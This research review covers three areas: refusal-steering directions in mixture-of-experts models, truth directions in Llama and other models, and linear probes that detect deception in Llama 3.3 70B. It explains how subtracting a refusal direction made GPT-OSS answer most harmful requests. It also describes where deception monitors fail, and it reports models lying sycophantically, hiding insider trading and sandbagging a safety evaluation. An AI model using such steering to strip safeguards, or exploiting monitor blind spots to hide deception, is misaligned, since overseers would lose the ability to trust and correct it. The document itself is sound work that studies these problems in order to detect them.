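Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, did control GPT-OSS's refusals with one direction, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 10 to 94%. They made the model answer without writing a chain of thought, which may explain why their result differs. However, they also subtracted the direction instead of ablating it, which can push an activation well past zero along that direction. And they searched many layers and token positions for the most effective candidate, and a wider search is more likely to find a direction that works.

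The missing chain of thought may not explain everything, because steering in Yang and colleagues' model worked best when the model wrote new reasoning and less well when it wrote none. GPT-OSS may differ because OpenAI trained it differently. Its reasoning does affect its refusals. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, GPT-OSS refused in all seven cases. Reasoning that described requests as harmless reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat run. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with refusals that depend partly on text the model writes after the prompt. Settling the conflict would require testing Marbut and colleagues' direction with the chain of thought switched back on.

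### Which components write the refusal signal

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has one MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{chosen}} p_e \, \text{FFN}_e(x)$$

Here $\text{FFN}_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $p_e$ is the weight that expert gets from the router, a small component that picks the experts. A direction estimated from the residual stream combines contributions from attention, the experts and all earlier layers. It can work even if we don't know which of them produced the signal.

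Marbut and colleagues first checked that steering the whole residual stream works in three such models. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered in full without a system prompt.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Experts used per token | Answered, unsteered | Answered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.3 | 3.6 | 4 of 32 | 10% | 94% |
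| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 12.9 | 2 of 8 | 46% | 92% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 6.9 | 1.3 | 8 of 64 | 64% | 90% |

They then computed directions from the outputs of the experts alone. At the layer and token position where steering the whole stream had worked best, a direction from one expert achieved 54% of the full success rate on average, and directions from all the experts together achieved 61%. Both figures rose to 78% when they could choose another location. The experts therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but some of it reaches the residual stream through attention or from earlier layers. The best location for steering through the experts also usually differed from the best location for steering the whole stream.

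The models behind these averages differed widely. With a long safety-related system prompt, the single-expert direction at the fixed location achieved 95% of the full success rate in OLMoE but 1% in Mixtral. Across all three models, the two fixed-location methods averaged 76% of the full rate without a system prompt, 54% with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and 43% with the long prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention brings in refusal instructions from the prompt. That would also fit the earlier results for Llama 2, whose larger models kept refusing under a long safety prompt after ablation. But nobody has yet tested this by isolating the attention part.

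The router's choices were a poor guide to where the signal comes from. Some experts process harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, and earlier work called them "safety experts". GPT-OSS was the only model in which directions from these experts steered refusal better than directions from randomly chosen experts. Even there, the router spread its weight so evenly that the four chosen experts together received about 15% of it, compared with 12.5% if all 32 had been weighted equally. When the top expert for a token has nearly the same weight as each of the next three, its rank is little evidence of where the signal comes from.

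Steering through the experts also damaged the text more. In GPT-OSS, 27 to 59% of replies, depending on the method, neither refused nor gave a real answer, compared with 10% when the team steered the whole residual stream.

### Size compared with design and training

Model size does not seem to explain why a single direction fails to control refusal in some models. At the largest scale, *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that a single direction still controlled much of the refusal behaviour of a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, although some refusals persisted. GPT-OSS, the clearest exception to single-direction control, has only 20 billion parameters. Results also differed between models of similar size. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, intervening on a single direction removed every refusal in two of the dense models and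 about half in the third, though all three have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The main sign of a size effect is that larger models supported cones of more dimensions when Wollschläger and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more directions that control refusal. Activations have 1,536 entries in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. Having more working directions does not mean that each one works less well. Width also does not explain GPT-OSS, whose activations have 2,880 entries, fewer than the 4,096 of Llama 3.1 8B.

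Size has no consistent effect on how models word their refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and recorded features of each refusal, such as apologies, moral disapproval and offers of other help. The frequencies of these features differed on average by 2.4 percentage points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and by 8.7 points between Qwen3 8B and 32B. The larger Qwen model apologised in 61% of its refusals and the smaller one in 14%. Turning reasoning on or off changed the frequencies by 2.0 points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that training methods may account for the differences.

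The wording of refusals depended more on a model's age. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Wording is weak evidence about internal directions, but it affects how researchers measure them, because a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" can miss most of a newer model's refusals. Yang and colleagues checked such a list against human labels for their reasoning model and found that it identified only 36% of the refusals, compared with 84% for a trained classifier.

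Design and training explain the exceptions better than size does, and reasoning training seems to matter more than mixture-of-experts design. Steering the whole residual stream worked in all three of Marbut and colleagues' models, while Yang and colleagues found that reasoning text counteracted it in a dense model. The evidence is still circumstantial because, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, the models in that study differ in developer, size and training. A cleaner experiment would compare versions of one base model with and without reasoning training, or repeat the same ablation at several sizes within one family of reasoning models.

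## Truth directions from Llama 2 to the models of 2026

Researchers can count refusals in a model's output before and after an intervention, but it is harder to check whether the model represents a statement as true. A model can output a falsehood that it represents as false, and true sentences differ from false ones in other ways, such as how often people write them. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that Llama 2 models represent truth along a direction, and that this direction is more general in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Later studies have found much more about where truth directions fail than about how model size affects them.

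### Truth and plausibility

Marks and Tegmark defined truth narrowly, as the accuracy of a plain factual sentence. Their definition excluded wrong answers to questions, insincere opinions and falsehoods that a user requests. They generated most of their statements from templates, so the sentences in a dataset share one form and one topic.

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
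| neg_cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | True |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True |
| larger_than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| smaller_than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True |

They also joined pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or", and borrowed three less tidy datasets from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements.

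Because language models learn by predicting text, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting plausibility. Truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gives a statement in the cities dataset, and at 0.95 in the Spanish dataset. When the statements are negated, the correlations become −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most probable country, so true statements become less probable than false ones.

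As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These plausibility probes did well on the Spanish dataset but did worse than chance on others, especially where true statements were improbable. Plausibility therefore can't explain how a probe could classify both kinds of dataset correctly.

### Transfer at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

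To choose which activations to probe for truth, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations over the statement's last word and full stop moved the answer towards "TRUE", so they trained their probes on activations from there. The 70B model fitted this pattern less well, because information collected at the end of the sentence for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

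Their main probe, which they call the mass-mean probe, uses the difference in means, here between true and false statements:

$$p_{\text{mm}}(x) = \sigma(r \cdot x), \qquad r = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

For new statements from the training dataset, they replace $r$ with the tilted direction $\Sigma^{-1} r$. The tilt depends on how activations vary in that dataset, so they leave it out when they test transfer to other datasets.

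They compared this probe with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates statements from their opposites without using truth labels. With all three methods, probes transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, although the two kinds of sentence have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false.

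In plots of the number comparisons, the 7B model's activations cluster by surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separate from false ones, but in opposite directions for the "larger" and "smaller" datasets. In the 70B model, true and false statements separate along a common direction in both datasets. This suggests that the differences are related to model size, though the evidence comes from three models in one family.

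### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two labelled Spanish translations and a third without a label, and added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the third. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

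An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. For the reverse test, they subtracted the direction from true statements. They ran these tests only on the 13B and 70B models.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
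| cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and neg_cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| plausibility | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can therefore control a verdict about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13B model the mass-mean direction worked far better than logistic regression, but part of that gap may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights $w$, that gives a push of length

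$$\lVert \theta \rVert = \lVert r \rVert \cos(w, r)$$

The mass-mean probe gets the full length of $r$, while a logistic regression probe whose cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.3 gets less than a third of it.

A more serious complication is that the plausibility direction moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54, though the data used to find it had no truth labels. Truth and plausibility nearly coincide in the Spanish statements used for this test, so a push towards "plausible" could produce many of the same answers as a push towards "true". Repeating the test on negated statements would separate the two effects.

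The causal results also show no clear trend with size. When trained on data about cities, mass-mean directions were slightly less effective in the 70B model than in the 13B model, while logistic regression directions were much more effective in the 70B model.

### Why "not" misleads a probe

A probe trained on the cities dataset can fail on neg_cities, which contains the same statements in negated form. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second property, such as how closely the model associates a city with a country. That association is equally strong in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

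Suppose that truth shifts activations by a vector $t$ and close association shifts them by $a$, at right angles to $t$. The difference between true and false statements is then $t + a$ in cities and $t - a$ in neg_cities, and the cosine similarity of the two directions is

$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2}$$

If $a$ is twice as long as $t$, the similarity is −0.6, and the cities probe tends to classify negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, the similarity is 0. If $a$ is half as long as $t$, the similarity is 0.6 and the probe transfers. Marks and Tegmark saw this progression within Llama 2 13B, where the two directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

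Training on statements together with their opposites helps because averaging $t + a$ and $t - a$ cancels the association $a$ and leaves $t$, even though the opposites add no new facts about cities. For number comparisons, pairing "larger" with "smaller" cancels the effect of whether the first number is the larger one, and this improved transfer even to sentences that mention no numbers. However, the mass-mean probe trained on both city datasets classified poorly in the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

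### A truth direction and a polarity direction

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this explanation into a method. They model the activation at the end of a statement with two directions, which we can write as

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements of both kinds. The polarity direction $t_P$ also separates them, but with the order reversed for negated statements, as with association in the cities example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, which is why it can fail on negated ones.

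Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Their classifier, which estimates both directions from labelled statements, was 94% accurate on simple statements and 93.8% accurate in 52 scenarios where the model itself produced the lies.

"Universal" here means that the structure appears in several models and carries over to new topics and sentence forms. It doesn't mean that $t_G$ is a single property inside the model, since several narrower properties could add up to the same direction if they agree on all the statements tested.

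### How the direction changes from layer to layer

The two-dimensional account was based on one layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of four chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Llama and two from Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the cities dataset classified new city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers, it worked on both the negated statements and the original kind.

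The sizes of the two directions account for the change. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and from about layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. If the general and polarity directions are at right angles, the formula above gives a similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

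Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of truth directions. Both directions are still useful for describing that process, because their changing proportions explain the failure in early layers and the recovery in later ones. But a transfer score from a single layer may depend as much on the choice of layer as on the model.

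### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model has to do to judge a statement. Their easiest tasks need one or two facts about cities. Harder ones need counting, as in a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, or arithmetic with up to three operations. Probes could detect the truth of simple factual statements in early to middle layers, but that of arithmetic and counting statements only in later layers.

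The probes began to fail when statements required counting more than two cities. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, and a probe trained on such statements was almost perfect. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city statements, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Most of the drop appeared with three cities. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

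The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 shows that the model had some information about the harder statements that the simpler probe missed. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could answer these questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't evaluate three operations while reading an equation, it can't represent whether the equation is true. A larger model might be able to, so its truth directions could well fail only on more difficult statements. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

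Truth directions also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two formats were almost at right angles in some layers. Directions from differently worded questions were very similar to one another. Adding a question also helped some probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the prompt had no question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it did.

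Both parts of the prompt seem necessary. Without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements, and replacing the question with an unrelated sentence brought no comparable gain in transfer. The model may be computing a true-or-false answer at the token the probe reads.

Other studies also found that context affects truth directions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two sets of directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle ones, and context usually widened the separation between true and false. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

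### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth while keeping difficulty roughly constant. The five kinds were truth by definition ("a triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and judgements of right and wrong. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key results on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion.

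A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, which is good evidence that the kinds share something in the model's activations.

The same probes did little better than chance on two datasets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 8.5% of cases. For the honest replies, they used the same question and biography but had the user favour the model's original answer.

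In Ying and colleagues' second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the user first asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then complies with the request, so they label true statements as lies. Whether these are really lies is debatable, but the reversed labels help show what a probe tracks. A probe that always tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked compliance with the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements had AUROCs near neither value, so the request to pretend must have changed the signal they tracked. A probe trained on the inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

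A probe trained on all the datasets together nevertheless worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that training on one dataset fails to find. This fits the finding in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, 2024) that more varied training datasets improve transfer much more than additional examples do.

A probe can succeed on every dataset even if the model has no single shared representation of truth. For example, if three kinds of truth shift activations along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they have no direction in common, yet a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) classifies all three. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be mixtures of specific ones.

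Ying and colleagues also used the repeated projection from *Null It Out* to look for directions specific to one dataset. After removing the directions that worked on all or several datasets, they still found some that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the rest. In another test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes trained on other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but transferred to some kinds and failed on others. The different kinds of truth therefore seem to share some directions and not others, which is what they mean by a spectrum.

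### Predicting transfer from the geometry of two probes

Earlier researchers had found truth probes for different tasks nearly at right angles and concluded that the tasks had no truth direction in common. But ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lay in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

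$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, weighting by variance raises the similarity to (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which varies little, so they give almost every example nearly the same score.

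Across pairs of datasets, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other ($R^2$ = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world, and a probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions. In both cases, the ordinary similarity between the probes trained on the two datasets was near zero.

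The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test dataset is almost perfect, so any other probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. Calculating the similarity requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie to train that second probe, and a researcher who had those examples could measure transfer directly. The formula therefore explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie for which they have no labelled examples.

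It also affects how to read the finding by Poulis and colleagues that a question in the prompt turns truth directions by almost 90 degrees, because they measured this with ordinary cosine similarity. Their transfer tests, which showed sharp drops in some layers, are better evidence that the prompt matters.

### What training a chat model changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 8B and 70B. They trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethical truth, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions, compared with 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model. The truth and sycophancy probes were also less similar in the chat versions.

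The change was about as large in the 70B model as in the 8B one. In the Qwen models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues restricted the probe weights more strongly during training, so the finding is less certain outside the Llama family. They suggest the separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test this by changing the geometry and measuring sycophancy.

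They tested whether truth directions improve factual answers only in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 questions, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering with directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only 1.05. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but they were changing a verdict on a statement already in the prompt. Making a model judge a false sentence as true seems much easier than making it recall the right fact.

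### Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of the effect of model size after Marks and Tegmark. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
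| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 |

The count rises with model size, but probes with random scores would pass 0.5 on three of the six topics on average, so four successes are weak evidence of transfer. A probe that falls below 0.5 on all six tends to rank statements backwards, as the polarity direction would make it do, which suggests a problem other than missing information. Llama 3.1 8B also matched the larger but older Llama 2 13B, and Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability.

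The choice of layer could explain part of the trend. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 33 of 80 for the 70B models, which is at a similar relative depth. In the 8B model, these layers are close to where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity and general directions equally strong. Probes from a later layer of that model might have succeeded on more topics. Larger models may form a more general representation of truth, or they may form the same one at a relatively earlier layer. Probing every layer at each model size would help distinguish these explanations.

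Truth cones can also be compared across model sizes. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, adapted the search that Wollschläger and colleagues had used for refusal. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, and looked for cones (sets of directions) whose removal turns correct answers into wrong ones. They say their models range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but their results cover models of 2 to 14 billion. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over directions drawn from each cone.

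| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

In both families, only the smallest model loses much of the effect as dimensions are added. This resembles the trend for refusal cones, but Qwen 14B shows no sign of further improvement over Qwen 7B.

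It is also unclear whether these cones represent truth. Yu and colleagues selected directions by two tests: removing the direction had to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" on true statements, and adding it had to change the answer from "No" to "Yes" on false ones. A direction that simply makes the model say "Yes" would pass both. The effect was strongest at the last token and about 60 to 75% of the way through the layers, where the model may already be computing its answer. Asking the model to say "Yes" when a statement is false would distinguish a direction for truth from one for saying "Yes".

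Nobody appears to have published a test of whether truth directions become more general above 70 billion parameters. The largest models in these studies are the 70B versions of Llama 2, 3.1 and 3.3, which are all dense. Some recent work has gone back to smaller models. One example is *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), which builds on the two-dimensional account. Researchers have tried probes for a model's own lies on much larger models, but detecting a lie is a different task from judging whether a sentence is true. For truth directions, the evidence of a trend with size comes mainly from two generations of Llama models, and in the newer generation the 70B model still failed to connect sycophantic lies with other falsehoods.

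## A deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B and its transfer to other datasets

Truth probes did little better than chance on Llama 3.3 70B's sycophantic lies. Another approach is to train a probe on deception itself, using a model's activations under instructions to be honest or to deceive. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published a probe of this kind for the same model in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The probe ranked deceptive responses above honest ones almost perfectly, even in scenarios very different from its training data. Similar probes have mostly done much worse on other datasets and models.

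### Learning from instructions to deceive

The main training set follows a recipe from Zou and colleagues (2023). It pairs each short factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers put the statement into the model's reply themselves, so the reply is identical in both cases and only the instruction can make the activations differ.

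A further precaution, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), is to leave out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe then learns from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the sentence true or false. This stops it from simply learning to recognise false sentences.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these activations, taken from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. To score a new response of $n$ tokens, they average the scores of its tokens:

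$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i + b)$$

They trained a second probe on responses to simple roleplaying scenarios, in which the model plays a character who has an incentive to lie.

The first training set avoids differences in wording, but it is unclear what the probe learns from it. An instruction to pretend to be deceptive may give the model something like an intention to mislead. It also puts the idea of deception into the context and gives the model an unpleasant character to play. A probe could use any of these three differences to separate the two classes.

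### Tests on insider trading, sandbagging and roleplay

The researchers tested the probes on responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written itself. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Dataset | Deceptive behaviour | Honest responses | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | The model trades shares on inside information and conceals this | 80 | 91 |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation | 512 | 420 |
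| Roleplaying | The model plays a character with a reason to lie, and lies | 84 | 203 |

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the evaluation datasets. The team also reported that the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca's ordinary instructions. An independent researcher later recalculated nine of the published AUROC values from the scores Apollo Research released and got exactly the same numbers.

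These results do not show that the probe can catch deception that cannot be detected from the text. The team also gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although the team had spent more effort on improving the probes. In its summary of the work, Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the team says it most wants to test cases where the transcript does not reveal the deception.

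### Honest responses that the probe flags

Some of the probe's false alarms have a recognisable cause, such as an honest confession of earlier deception. In other cases, the scores of individual tokens looked reasonable but their average was misleading. Apollo Research shows one honest response that the probe flagged for no apparent reason.

The probe scored honest responses in the deception scenarios far higher than ordinary Alpaca replies. The team concluded that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the text is deceptive. The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat, and the rate could be much higher among honest responses about fraud, secrets or lying.

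The probe trained on roleplay separated honest from deceptive responses well, but it did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat, so any threshold that caught the deception would also flag a great deal of harmless text. In a third method, the team added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" to the end of each transcript, then applied a probe to the activations there. This separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

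Natarajan and colleagues saw similar false alarms when they used the instruction recipe on Gemma 2 9B. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. The probe may also have responded to the prompt's encouragement to mislead, in which case it would have flagged any reply.

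The deceptive examples may be mislabeled. Chughtai, who helped develop the original probe, later examined this problem with Smith and Nanda in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A model that plays a lying character may not meet this definition, because it may only be following instructions without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's usual answer may still be sincere. If the examples are mislabeled, a probe could score highly on roleplay and still miss a model that deceives its developers for its own reasons.

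### An error in the threshold

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reported that they could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method described in the original paper averages the token scores within each Alpaca reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pools the token scores from all the replies and sets the threshold so that 1% of the individual scores exceed it.

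The two methods can give different thresholds when replies vary in length. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the other 20 have five tokens each, all scoring 2. Only 100 of the 98,100 tokens score 2, so the top 1% of tokens begins just below 1. A threshold there flags all 20 short replies, or 2% of replies instead of 1%. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether short replies caused the problem in the real data. But the correct threshold must have been higher than the original, because the probe caught fewer deceptive responses after the correction.

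On the roleplaying dataset, the share of deception the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly affect how much deception the probe caught.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. At the corrected rate, the probe catches about 73 of them and misses 27. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so only one flagged response in 15 is deceptive. At the original rate of 96%, the probe would have missed 4 deceptive responses, and one flagged response in 11 would have been deceptive. The correction therefore changes the number of missed cases more than the proportion of flagged responses that are false alarms.

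Such a probe could still be useful as a first filter. The 1,070 or so flagged responses would include 73 deceptive ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. This advantage shrinks if many of the honest responses are about deception. For example, if 2,000 of them were fiction and the probe flagged 20% of these, there would be about 380 more false alarms.

### How far deception probes transfer

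In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a much broader test than the original three scenarios. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 responses from four open models. A response counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and the benchmark takes a model's belief to be what it consistently says when nothing pressures it to lie. Two of the datasets come from models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie, while the rest use prompts.

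*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the seven datasets. The benchmark used a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had intended.

Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the original experiment, also had one of the worst results. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, such as ones about biological weapons, that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way but at the model's middle layer. Their probe ranked the lies well, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

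Even the better ranking may not come from detecting lies. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial, without using activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. The opposite rule, which treats every denial as honest, would have an AUROC of 0.084 (1 − 0.916), close to the original probe's 0.12. Both probes could therefore be responding mainly to the words "I do not know", with the original probe scoring them as more honest.

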